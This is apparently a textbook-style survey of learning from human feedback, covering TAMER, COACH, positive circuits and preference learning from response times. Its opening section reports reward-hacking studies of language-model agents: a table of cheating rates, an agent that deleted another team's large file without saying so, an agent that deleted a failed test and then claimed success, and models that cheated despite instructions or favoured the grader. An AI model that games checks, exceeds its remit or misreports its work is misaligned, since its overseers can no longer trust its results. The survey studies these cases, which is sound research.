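Language-model agents also learn from proxies, such as whether their code passes a set of tests. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines *reward hacking* as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Reward hacking is hard to measure because human inspectors and AI judges can both miss it, so Efroni plants loopholes in the tasks and automatically records when an agent uses one.

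The broadest current comparison comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test scores 20 models by the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating included tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that undermined it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

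| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting the deletion. Similarly, a robot could bring coffee promptly but ruin the carpet.

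The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, but the order near the top is less certain. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. An average over 25 scenarios can also hide a consistent failure, because a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the rest would score 4 per cent. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and has written rules on conflicts of interest, but AI developers also buy private evaluations from it.

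Rates in ordinary use may differ from those in constructed scenarios. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success and severe evasion of monitoring in about 2 per cent each. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported the conversion as complete. Agents seem to misbehave more on harder or more adversarial work. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that when the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

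An agent can still pursue the score when told to follow the designer's intent. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces a 2025 test by the evaluator METR in which a model cheated 80 per cent of the time with the original prompt. The rate was 95 per cent when the prompt asked it to use only methods the designer probably intended, and 80 per cent when the prompt said "Please do not cheat". Current models may respond better. Training can reinforce cheating, since a cheat that succeeds earns reward. Rogero describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which the model o3 increasingly favoured the grading program over human instructions during training.

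Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how agents respond to evidence about whether a cheat is acceptable. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents running on six leading models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Nearly all agents copied a cheat labelled "accepted". Most also copied a cheat labelled "rejected", although that label should count heavily against copying for an agent that wants to know what its designers will tolerate. After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34 per cent still cheated.

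## Reading praise and criticism given while the robot acts

A designer who writes a reward function has to foresee where the robot will use it. Ana can avoid that problem by watching the robot work and saying "good" or "bad" as it goes, which researchers call *evaluative feedback*. This asks little of her, since she can judge a route without knowing how to program the robot. But the robot has to decide what each "good" measures. There are three main readings:

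- the immediate reward r(s, a) of the action a that it has just taken in state s
- the long-run value of the action, Q(s, a), which also counts the rewards the robot can expect afterwards
- the *advantage* of the action, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the average long-run value of what the robot usually does in that state

Suppose Ana is careful, so the hall is worth 2 to her, the detour 1 and the carpet 0. The robot has been crossing the carpet. Today it turns into the passage that leads to the detour, and Ana says "good".

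If the robot treats Ana's "good" as immediate reward and adds up rewards over time, its best plan may be to turn into the passage, back out and turn in again. If it treats "good" as long-run value, only one of its three routes has been praised, so it takes the detour from then on. If it treats "good" as advantage, it concludes only that the detour is better than its usual behaviour. It then takes the detour more often but still tries other routes, and it can switch to the hall when Ana praises that too.

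A route's advantage changes as the robot's habits change. In this table, the robot takes its usual route 80 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent.

| Usual route | Average value V | Advantage of the carpet | Advantage of the hall | Advantage of the detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carpet | 0.3 | −0.3 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| detour | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| hall | 1.7 | −1.7 | 0.3 | −0.7 |

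If Ana judges by advantage, she will first praise the detour, then say nothing about it and finally criticise it, even though her preferences haven't changed.

### TAMER: feedback as a full judgement

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". They reasoned that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects, so the program does not need to work them out again. It only has to learn to predict the trainer's marks and take the action with the highest prediction. In its simplest form, the prediction is a weighted sum w·f, where f lists the features of the state and action. After a mark h, the program updates the weights:

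w ← w + α (h − w·f) f

where α is a small step size. The program makes no update when it receives no mark, because the trainer may be distracted or may have left.

With α = 0.2 and all predictions starting at 0, Ana's "good" (+1) raises the prediction for the detour to 0.2. The robot then takes the detour every time, even if she stops praising it. To get it into the hall, she has to say "bad" until the prediction for the detour falls below the others. Knox and Stone expect good trainers to do this, and they found that TAMER needed no random exploration in their tests.

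Nine people trained TAMER to play the puzzle game Tetris. By the third game, their programs cleared an average of 66 lines per game. The best programs that learned without a trainer eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they learned nothing in their first hundred games or more. In a second task, 19 people taught a simulated car to rock its way out of a valley. TAMER did better than the self-taught programs at first, but one of them caught up after about five attempts.

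### COACH: feedback as improvement

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people's ratings depend on what the learner usually does. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking on certain cells. The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. In the first two rounds it was bad (it crossed the forbidden cells), alright (it took a long route around them) or good (it took the shortest route around them). In the third round, every dog took the long route. The workers scored each step from −50 to 50.

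| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Average rating of the first step in the third round |
|---|---|
| bad | 9.8 |
| alright | −18.3 |
| good | −10.8 |

The same step therefore earned mild praise from people who had seen a bad dog and criticism from the others. This is clear evidence that ratings depend on the learner's past behaviour. Treating ratings as a measure of advantage doesn't fit perfectly either. A dog that repeats its usual route has an advantage of 0, but people who had watched the alright dog rated the repetition clearly negatively, perhaps because they were losing patience.

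MacGlashan and colleagues then built COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which changes the policy directly:

θ ← θ + α f ∇π(s, a) ÷ π(s, a)

Here f is the feedback, π(s, a) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and θ is the policy's parameters. Changing θ in the direction of the gradient ∇π(s, a) makes the action more likely. Dividing by π(s, a) stops common actions from becoming more likely just because the robot takes them more often. If f equals the advantage, the average update points in the direction that raises expected reward fastest, so the policy converges to one that no small change can improve.

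Suppose the policy has one preference score per route and follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. When the robot takes the detour, Ana gives feedback equal to the detour's advantage, 0.7. With α = 1, the update raises the detour's probability from 0.10 to 0.25 and lowers the carpet's from 0.80 to 0.62. The hall's probability also rises, from 0.10 to 0.13, because the update lowers the carpet's score more than the hall's.

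One of the researchers used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned only the three simplest and tended to forget earlier lessons. In one test, the trainer gave TAMER many rapid rewards for staying still near a ball. When the trainer later gave a single reward for the same thing, the robot drove off. TAMER had learned to predict a large reward for staying, so the smaller one lowered its prediction. Under COACH, any praise strengthens the behaviour. These were demonstrations by an expert rather than measured trials, but the forgetting follows directly from TAMER's update rule.

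### Inferring a utility function from one "good"

TAMER learns to predict marks and COACH learns a policy, so neither infers what Ana wants. A robot that does infer what she wants can use the same distinction in its model of her. Suppose she says "good" rather than "bad" with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), where x is the quantity she is judging. Suppose also that fast, careful and quiet each start with probability 1/3.

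If x is the value of the route, the robot learns nothing from her "good" for the detour, because the detour is worth 1 under all three functions, and it goes back to the carpet. If x is the advantage over a robot that usually crosses the carpet, x is −1.7 if she is fast, 0.7 if she is careful and −1.5 if she is quiet. The probability that she is careful then rises to 0.665, and the robot takes the hall. The advantage reading also avoids a difficulty that affected worst-case planning, because adding a constant to every number in a row of Ana's table changes the values but not the advantages.

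### Three kinds of trainer

Since a robot can't know in advance how its trainer will give feedback, an algorithm should ideally work with several styles. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) compares three: the immediate reward, the advantage, and "policy feedback", which is 1 if the action matches the trainer's intended policy and 0 otherwise.

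According to the paper that introduced E-COACH, the original COACH can settle on a poor policy under immediate reward or policy feedback because it ignores the discount factor γ. In the paper's small example, going left eventually earns about 14 points and going right about 10, but the points on the left arrive later, so left is better only if γ is above 0.6. COACH behaves as if γ were 1, so it always goes left. E-COACH multiplies the update at step t by γᵗ, and the paper gives proofs that it converges under all three styles of feedback.

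In a 10-by-10 grid world, E-COACH learned well from all three kinds of feedback. So did Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates long-run values from immediate rewards. TAMER learned well from policy feedback, had difficulty with advantages and did badly with immediate rewards. The last result is unsurprising, since TAMER takes only the next mark into account. It may also matter less in practice, because a program gave all the feedback in these tests, and Shah, Halpern and colleagues note that human trainers seldom give marks that match immediate rewards.

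### When the robot mistakes progress for the goal

People often praise progress. Ana may say "good" when the robot picks up the cup, although a cup in the kitchen is no use to her yet. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show how badly a robot can behave if even a little of the value people anticipate from such steps gets into its reward function.

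Their example has three states, which in Ana's house could be waiting for an order (reward 0), holding the cup (−1) and handing it over (a large reward, say 20). After each delivery, the robot waits 15 steps on average for the next order. Delivering coffee therefore earns 19 points every 17 steps, or 1.12 per step. Suppose Ana's praise leads the robot to score holding the cup at +2 instead of −1. By that scoring, delivering coffee earns 22 points every 17 steps, or 1.29 per step, while standing still with the cup earns 2 per step. The robot therefore holds the cup indefinitely, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible.

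Marklund and colleagues describe the mistake as a mixture:

r̂ = (1 − m) r + m V*

where r is the true reward function, V* is the long-run value of each state under the best policy, and m is the degree of confusion between the two. (Rescaling r̂ or adding a constant makes no difference.) With the numbers above, m = 0.13 is enough to keep the robot in the kitchen. They prove that any fixed m above 0 produces the worst outcome if the final reward is large enough and the wait long enough. The proof covers only this three-state example, but they expect similar trouble wherever the robot can't often revisit the rewarding state and can linger in an unrewarding one on the way. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top of a ladder and stayed there instead of going on to finish the level.

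In theory, a robot could safely use the advantage over the best policy as its reward. The best action always scores 0 and every other action scores less, so the robot gains nothing by lingering. But Marklund and colleagues cite experiments in which agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated this advantage.

Evidence from comparisons also favours reading feedback as relative. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite 2022 research which found that regret, the shortfall from the best available behaviour, predicts people's choices between trajectories better than summed reward does. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to language models. Few researchers in this literature now defend treating feedback as ordinary reward, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls rejecting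 this view the central theoretical contribution of work on live human feedback.

### More praise than criticism

Trainers give more praise than criticism, even to robots that are failing. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, looked back at 46 people who had trained TAMER. They found that 45 had given more positive reward than negative, and the other had given equal amounts. The eight trainers whose Tetris programs could not clear ten lines per game also gave mostly praise.

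This causes trouble for a robot that adds up marks over a long future. Suppose Ana says "good" (+1) at every step towards her and nothing when the robot steps back. Pacing back and forth then earns an average of 0.5 per step, worth about 50 at γ = 0.99. Delivering the coffee ends the task and the praise, so the robot has a reason to keep pacing. Knox and Stone call this the problem of *positive circuits*.

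They tested it with 19 models of human feedback learned in the car task. When γ was 1, programs that maximised the predicted feedback performed as badly as possible under all 19 models, and at γ = 0.99 they did so under 18. As γ rose, the programs collected more predicted praise but did the task worse. In a second experiment, people trained a robot in a small grid world while it planned with a given γ. Robots that considered only the next piece of feedback reached the goal far more reliably than those with γ = 1 (p = 0.0006), though each group had at most ten trainers. Some trainers adapted, and when γ was 0.99 or above, most trainers gave more criticism than praise.

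The problem also exposes a gap in Shah, Halpern and colleagues' proof for policy feedback, which assumes that the intended policy earns a mark of 1 at every step forever. If the task ends when the robot reaches Ana, and she is now one step away, finishing earns 1, but repeatedly stepping away and back earns 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, which is worth about 9.7 at γ = 0.95.

Knox and Stone therefore recommend short-sighted learning for tasks that end at a goal, as in TAMER. But the trainer then has to judge every step, and the robot learns a route without learning where it leads. They also suggest making the task continue, so that reaching the goal takes the robot back to the start and the trainer keeps giving marks. In the grid world, this let robots with γ = 0.99 learn successfully. There was also evidence that they had learned where the goal was, which would help if someone blocked the usual path.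 But planners that mainly updated the values of nearby states still had trouble with generous trainers.

### Which action the mark refers to

A mark usually arrives 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event it judges, and by then a fast robot may have done several other things. Knox and Stone dealt with this in TAMER by dividing the credit among recent steps. Let g(x) be the probability density of a delay of x seconds. If step i began tᵢ seconds before the mark and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it, its credit is

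cᵢ = ∫ g(x) dx, from tᵢ₋₁ to tᵢ

The credit a step receives for a mark is the probability that the trainer was reacting to that step, assuming each mark refers to only one step. The credits for each mark add up to 1 over all the steps.

In the car task, they assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely, so g(x) = 2.5 in that range and 0 elsewhere. Suppose Ana's robot takes a step every 0.25 seconds and she says "good" just after it bumps into a chair.

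| Step | Seconds before "good" | Credit | Rise in predicted mark (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| bumps into a chair | 0 to 0.25 | 2.5 × 0.05 = 0.125 | 0.025 |
| slows down near the child | 0.25 to 0.5 | 2.5 × 0.25 = 0.625 | 0.125 |
| turns into the hall | 0.5 to 0.75 | 2.5 × 0.10 = 0.25 | 0.05 |

The last column uses TAMER's update rule with f replaced by the credit-weighted sum of the three steps' features, and with all predictions starting at 0. A robot that ignored the delay would give the bump all the credit. With the weighting, the bump still gets some credit, but over many marks it should gain less than the steps Ana regularly praises.

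COACH instead assumes a fixed feedback delay, which was 0.198 seconds on the wheeled robot. It also keeps an *eligibility trace*, a running total of recent gradients that shrinks by a factor λ at each step, so feedback affects earlier actions too. With λ = 0.95 and a decision every 33 milliseconds, an action's weight in the trace halves in about 0.45 seconds. The trainer could also reward a whole sequence of actions at once with a special +4 reward, which used λ = 0.9999 and so had a halving time of nearly four minutes.

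These methods treat the delay as a nuisance, although the time someone takes to choose can also show how strong their preference is. Delays can be much longer when a supervisor is distracted or waits to see whether the robot will recover. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) found in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* that when a supervisor takes over the controls late, the robot learns less about avoiding the original error. Their program learns which earlier actions were probably to blame by comparing stretches of behavior that led to a takeover with stretches that did not.

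### Feedback that is rare, wrong or stops

*DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) tested learners with a simulated trainer that had several human failings at once. The trainer could only say good or bad, often said nothing, and in some tests left after 30 rounds. Its feedback arrived on time with probability 0.3, one step late with probability 0.6 and two steps late with probability 0.1. The learners that allowed for delay did not have these probabilities and treated all three timings as equally likely.

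DQN-TAMER learns two functions. Q estimates long-run reward from the task itself, and H predicts the trainer's marks. The program takes the action with the highest

α_q Q(s, a) + α_h H(s, a)

where α_q and α_h are weights. They both start at 1, but α_h shrinks slightly at every step, so the trainer guides early exploration and the task reward takes over later.

In a maze, adding the marks to the task reward sped up learning when the marks arrived on time. When they came late, this learner did no better than one without feedback. Deep TAMER, a version of TAMER with a neural network, did particularly badly when marks were rare, and it stopped improving once the trainer left. DQN-TAMER outperformed the others in the maze and in a taxi game, but it needs a correctly specified task reward, which Ana's robot doesn't have.

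Arakawa and colleagues also trained a robot car in a real maze using a person's facial expressions, treating happiness as "good". The car learned the maze even though the program mistook positive for negative, or the reverse, in about 15 per cent of the expressions.

Tone of voice may help too, but the evidence is limited. Knierim, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning*, recorded 14 teachers who could say only "yes" and "no" to an agent that another participant secretly controlled. Praise again outnumbered criticism overall, and 13 of the 14 teachers said "no" more loudly than "yes". But loudness was significantly related to an action's advantage for only three teachers, and the relationship was weak.

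Other researchers have tried to replace deliberate feedback with brain signals. The brain automatically produces an electrical signal when a person notices an error, and *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) describes ways to use it as a reward. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), a robot arm trained only on task success succeeded 22 per cent of the time. Adding the decoded signal to the reward raised this to 37 per cent at the best weight tested but lowered it to 14 per cent at the heaviest. Results varied so widely that the best weight is uncertain. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) explores near-infrared measurements of brain activity for the same purpose.

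### Turning marks into comparisons

*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025), a recent successor to TAMER and COACH, still learns from ratings given while the agent acts, but does not assume that their size is accurate. It used recordings of 50 people who had each rated an agent continuously in three visual games, for five minutes in one and ten in each of the others. People often gave very different ratings to similar behaviour. Ji and Chen attribute this to changing standards, since a trainer may reward exploration early on and later expect results, though lapses of attention could have the same effect.

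Their program divides the ratings into five-second windows of ten ratings each and compares every pair within a window, which gives 45 comparisons per window. It counts two ratings as a tie if they differ by less than 5 per cent of the scale. It then uses the Boltzmann formula to learn a reward function from the comparisons, and continues training with that function after the person has left. A standard that drifts over ten minutes hardly changes in five seconds, so the comparisons remove most of the drift without a model of what the person expects.

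When the person gave good feedback, this worked better than learning from the raw ratings. A second version combines many people's reward models by taking a vote on each comparison. It worked well across different trainers and, in the more complex games, beat rewards designed by experts. Voting makes sense in a game where everyone wants the same result, but in Ana's house it could mix her dislike of wheel marks with her flatmate's wish for speed.

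## What the time taken to choose reveals

Delay made live feedback harder to interpret, because the robot had to work out which action each "good" referred to. But when the robot asks a question, the delay before the answer can help it judge how strong the person's preference is. Suppose it asks Ana, "Carpet or hall?" and she says "carpet". Her choice alone doesn't show how much she prefers that route, but she probably prefers it strongly if she answers at once and only slightly if she hesitates.

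The strength of a preference matters when outcomes are uncertain. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system choosing between a safe, mediocre action and one that usually turns out well but occasionally ends in catastrophe. If people only slightly prefer the good outcome to the mediocre one, the system should choose the safe action. Knowing the strength of preferences also lets a robot infer ones it hasn't observed. If Ana strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, the robot can infer that she prefers B to C.

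### How hesitation depends on the reward difference

The *drift-diffusion model*, which psychologists and neuroscientists have long used to explain quick decisions, predicts both the choice and the response time. A person choosing between two options builds up noisy evidence about which is better. After time τ, the evidence is

E(τ) = rτ + B(τ)

where r is the reward of the first option minus the reward of the second, and B(τ) is random noise with mean 0 and variance τ. The person picks the first option if the evidence reaches a threshold +a, and the second if it reaches −a. A higher threshold means a more cautious person, who answers more slowly but makes fewer mistakes. The model leads to two formulas:

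P(first option) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2ar))

mean time = a tanh(ar) ÷ r

When r = 0, the mean time to choose is a². The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument increases from 0. The first formula is the Boltzmann formula for two options with β = 2a. The drift-diffusion model therefore keeps the earlier model of choice and adds a prediction about time.

Now score the choice Y as +1 for the first option and −1 for the second. Its average, E[Y], is the probability of the first option minus the probability of the second, which works out as tanh(ar). Dividing this by the mean time E[T] gives r/a, so for a = 1

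r = E[Y] ÷ E[T]

At the moment of choice, the evidence equals aY, so its average is a E[Y]. The noise averages to zero, so the average evidence at that moment is also the drift r multiplied by the mean time E[T]. Therefore, a E[Y] = r E[T].

Here are the predictions for a = 1, with time in the model's own units.

| Reward difference r | Chance of choosing the first option | Mean time | Standard deviation of the time |
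|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 | 0.12 |

From choices alone, the robot can barely distinguish a difference of r = 2 from one of r = 4. Over 25 answers, someone with r = 2 makes no mistakes 64 per cent of the time, and someone with r = 4 makes none 99 per cent of the time. But the mean time taken to choose is almost twice as long when r = 2. A single time is too noisy to tell the two apart, but the average over 25 answers would have a standard error of about 0.06 for r = 2 and 0.02 for r = 4, so the robot would rarely confuse them.

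### One timed answer from Ana

The robot can also use a single response time in Bayes' rule. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give the joint probability density of a choice y and a time t:

p(y, t | r) = ½ f₀(t) × exp(a r y − r² t/2)

where f₀(t) is the density of response times when r = 0. It is the same for every candidate reward function, so it cancels. The choice affects the result through r, which has a sign, and the time affects it through r², which does not. Time therefore reveals how strong the preference is and the choice reveals its direction.

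The reward of the carpet minus the reward of the hall, r, is 1 when Ana is fast, −2 when she is careful and 3 when she is quiet. Each of these three possibilities starts with probability 1/3, and a = 1. The last column assumes that a chair later blocks the carpet, which leaves the hall and the detour, whose reward is 1 in all three cases.

| Ana says "carpet" after | fast | careful | quiet | Expected reward of the hall |
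|---|---|---|---|---|
| an unrecorded time | 0.464 | 0.009 | 0.526 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.230 | 0.008 | 0.762 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.494 | 0.012 | 0.494 | 1.01 |
| 1.0 | 0.872 | 0.010 | 0.118 | 1.76 |

Without knowing how long the person took to answer, the robot can hardly tell whether they want it to be fast or quiet, much as it couldn't when Ana carried her own cup across the carpet. A quick answer makes it much more likely that they want quiet, so the robot should take the detour when the chair is in the way. After a slow answer, it should take the hall.

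This works only if Ana was thinking about the routes the whole time. If she was stirring a sauce when the robot asked, her slow answer of "carpet" is weak evidence of how much she minds noise near the child, but the robot would still conclude that she is probably fast.

### Learning a reward function from many timed answers

A robot that learns from thousands of comparisons usually gets only one answer to each, so it can't compute a mean response time for any of them. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combined choices and times in a *linear bandit*, a setting in which the reward is a weighted sum of features and the algorithm picks which pairs of options to ask about. The method needed far less data than learning from choices alone, but its guarantee for a given question holds only as the number of answers to that question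 grows.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, wanted a method that works when the learner has no control over the questions and the reward function may be a neural network. Since the average choice equals r(X) multiplied by the mean time for the pair X, an obvious approach is to minimise the average of

(Y − r(X) t(X))²

where t(X) is an estimate of the mean time. This naive loss works badly because t(X) is hard to estimate. The true mean time is a strongly curved function of the features even when the reward function is a simple weighted sum. Any error in t(X) also goes straight into the reward. With a true r of 2, the average choice is 0.964 and the mean time is 0.482. If the learner's estimate of the mean time is 0.40, it gets r = 0.964 ÷ 0.40 = 2.41.

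Sawarni and colleagues correct this with a second term:

(Y − (T − t(X)) r̃(X) − r(X) t(X))²

where T is the time the person actually took and r̃(X) is a rough first guess at the reward difference, which can come from the choices alone. If t(X) is too low, the recorded times will on average be longer than t(X), and the new term makes up most of the difference. For a single pair, the remaining error in r is

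(true mean time − t) × (true r − r̃) ÷ t

so it depends on the product of two errors. With t = 0.40 and a first guess of 1.6, the learner gets 2.08, which is much closer to 2. Statisticians call a loss with this property *Neyman-orthogonal*: a small error in either preliminary estimate has no first-order effect on the final one.

Response times help most when preferences are strong. If a learner uses choices alone, the variance of its estimate grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, because people almost never choose the worse option and the learner needs those mistakes to tell how strong the preference is. If it also uses times, with the corrected loss, the variance grows only about linearly. For one comparison repeated n times with r = 2, the formulas of Sawarni and colleagues give a variance of about 14/n from choices alone and 2.1/n from choices with times. With r = 4, the variances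 are 746/n and 4.0/n, so a learner using choices alone would need nearly 190 times as many answers for the same precision.

These figures assume that the learner knows the threshold a. If it doesn't, it can still learn r/a, which is enough to rank the options. In a simulation with thresholds from 0.5 to 2.5, unknown to the learner, the mean squared error was 13.1 to 20.2 with choices alone, 10.3 to 13.2 with the naive loss and 9.3 to 10.1 with the corrected loss. But when the learner used its estimates to pick the better option in new pairs, it did almost equally well with the naive and corrected losses, and better with either than with choices alone. The correction mostly improved the estimates of preference strength, which the robot needs only when it has to weigh one preference against another.

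Sawarni and colleagues also ran an experiment with Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about 500,000 images that AI models generated from text. The corrected loss produced lower error and better choices than either alternative. However, the choices and response times in the data came from a drift-diffusion simulation driven by PickScore, a program that scores images. The experiment shows that the method can learn a complicated reward function when the model of timing is right, but it does not test whether human response times fit that model.

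### Time spent reading the question

A recorded response time includes the time it takes to hear or read the question, which the formulas leave out. Researchers often treat this delay as constant for pictures, but for text it depends on the length and difficulty of the passage.

Sawarni and colleagues state that a wrong estimate of the delay has only a second-order effect on their result, but their argument has a gap. If the learner overlooks 0.3 units of reading time, T and t(X) are both too long by 0.3. The error cancels in T − t(X), so that difference can't correct it. The last term of the loss still uses the inflated t(X), so a true r of 2 is estimated as 0.964 ÷ 0.782 = 1.23, and a true r of 4 as 1.82. Overlooking a constant delay therefore keeps the preferences in the right order but makes the strong ones look much weaker than they are.

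Echenique and colleagues show how to estimate a constant delay from the recorded times and subtract it. For long texts, they suggest instead including the difficulty of the comparison as another feature in the reward difference. A household robot has an easier job, since it can start timing when it finishes speaking.

### Comparing each person only with themselves

People also differ in how fast they answer. If Ana's brother takes three times as long as she does to make any choice, a robot that pooled their times would mistake his strong preferences for weak ones. ResponseRank, a method by Kaufmann and colleagues, avoids this by comparing times only within a group of similar answers, such as those one person gave in one session. Within a group, it uses only the order of the times, so it needs no formula linking seconds to rewards.

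The program first sorts the comparisons in a group from the fastest answer to the slowest. It then adds an imaginary comparison with a strength of 0 at the end. The strength s of a real comparison is the utility of the chosen option minus the utility of the other. The probability of the whole ranking is a product with one factor for each place:

exp(s of the comparison in this place) ÷ Σ exp(s of every comparison not yet placed)

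Training adjusts the utility function to make the observed rankings probable. Suppose Ana answered one question quickly and another slowly. If the utility function gives the quick answer a strength of 2 and the slow one 1, the ranking has probability 0.49. With the strengths swapped, it falls to 0.22. The imaginary comparison at the end of the ranking pushes every strength above 0, and so pushes the utility function towards giving the chosen option the higher utility. When a group has only one comparison, its probability follows the ordinary Boltzmann formula, so the program can mix timed and untimed answers.

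In simulations, Kaufmann and colleagues divided the comparisons into five groups and multiplied the times in each group by a random factor, to imitate fast and slow people. ResponseRank matched the standard choice-only method using 61 to 83 per cent of the data, depending on how they generated the choices and times. The gain was smallest with drift-diffusion times, which were the noisiest. With those times, ResponseRank predicted 77.7 per cent of new choices correctly, compared with 76.3 per cent for the choice-only method. When it ignored the groups and ranked all the times together, its accuracy fell to 69.9 per cent, below that of the choice-only method.

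Grouping answers by person doesn't remove every distortion. If Ana answers 200 questions in one evening and slows down as she gets tired, her later answers will look like weak preferences. Grouping answers over shorter periods would help, but it leaves fewer answers to compare in each group. Skill also varies by subject. Someone who knows a lot about coffee may choose instantly between two beans she likes almost equally, but take a long time to choose between two carpets, even though she would hate one of them.

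Kaufmann and colleagues also tried real response times, with discouraging results. They used MultiPref, a collection of 10,461 pairs of AI-written answers that includes how long each judgement took. Four of the 227 annotators judged each pair. The researchers trained reward models on one judgement per pair and tested them on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2. For the models that used response times, they grouped the judgements by annotator and text length, which should have corrected for much of the difference in working speed and reading time.

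| What the training used besides choices | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| nothing | 52.6% |
| random rankings | 47.7% |
| response times | 47.2% |
| annotators' own ratings of strength | 53.2% |
| agreement among the four annotators | 55.6% |

Rankings based on time did no better than random ones. A likely reason is that the recorded time included rating several qualities of each answer and writing justifications, which has little to do with how hard the choice was. Agreement was a useful signal, but measuring it requires four people to judge each pair, whereas response time can be recorded for every judgment without extra work.

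### Many people who answer once each

Companies that train language models often collect choices from large numbers of anonymous people who disagree. When these choices are pooled, the majority can favour the option that is worth less on average. Suppose 60 per cent of a robot's customers are fast and 40 per cent are careful. The carpet is worth 1 more than the hall to a fast customer and 2 less to a careful one, so on average it is worth 0.2 less. Yet 53.6 per cent of the answers will favour the carpet when a = 1. Careful customers care twice as much, but each of their answers still counts only once, and collecting more answers would not correct the result.

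Their response times show that they care more. Echenique and colleagues assume that everyone has the same threshold a but a different reward difference, and they estimate the average reward difference from

(1/n) Σ yᵢ w(tᵢ)

where yᵢ is person i's choice, +1 or −1, and w(tᵢ) is a weight that depends on the time. They derive the only smooth weight function that makes the average come out right for every mixture of people. With a = 1, an answer after 0.2 units counts as 4.0, one after 0.5 units as 1.0, one after 1 unit as 0.16 and one after 2 units as 0.004. The careful customers in the example tend to answer faster, so their choices get more weight.

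The threshold is usually unknown, but the program can estimate it from the fastest answers. Echenique and colleagues compute L(λ), the average of exp(−λtᵢ), for a large λ. Slow answers contribute almost nothing to this average. The remaining answers are so fast that their timing depends mainly on how far the evidence had to travel, so −log L(λ) ÷ √(2λ) approaches the threshold a as λ and the number of answers grow. An improved version compares the results for λ and 4λ, which removes most of the error. From the estimated threshold and the weights, the program can recover the average preference even if each person answers only once and nobody records who they are. It could not do this from choices alone, because choices depend only on the product of a and r, which leaves the scale of the rewards unknown.

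Differences in people's thresholds are a serious problem for this method. Suppose Ana's brother has the same reward difference as she does, r = 2, but a threshold of 2 instead of 1. He takes 1.0 unit of time on average to choose and she takes 0.48, so he looks much less interested although he is only more cautious. When thresholds vary, the estimate settles on the lowest threshold in the group. Echenique and colleagues point out that the result is still roughly right if the thresholds are close together, and that using a separate threshold for each type of task or interface can help. This doesn't help if every group includes cautious people who can't be identified.

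The researchers tested the method on 13,793 choices made by 98 people in an earlier study. Each choice was between a smaller reward today and a reward of 10 after a delay of one day to a year. They first estimated each person's preferences separately and averaged them to get a target. They then drew up to 5,000 choices, leaving out the names of the people who made them, and tried to recover the direction of that target, meaning the relative importance of money and delay.

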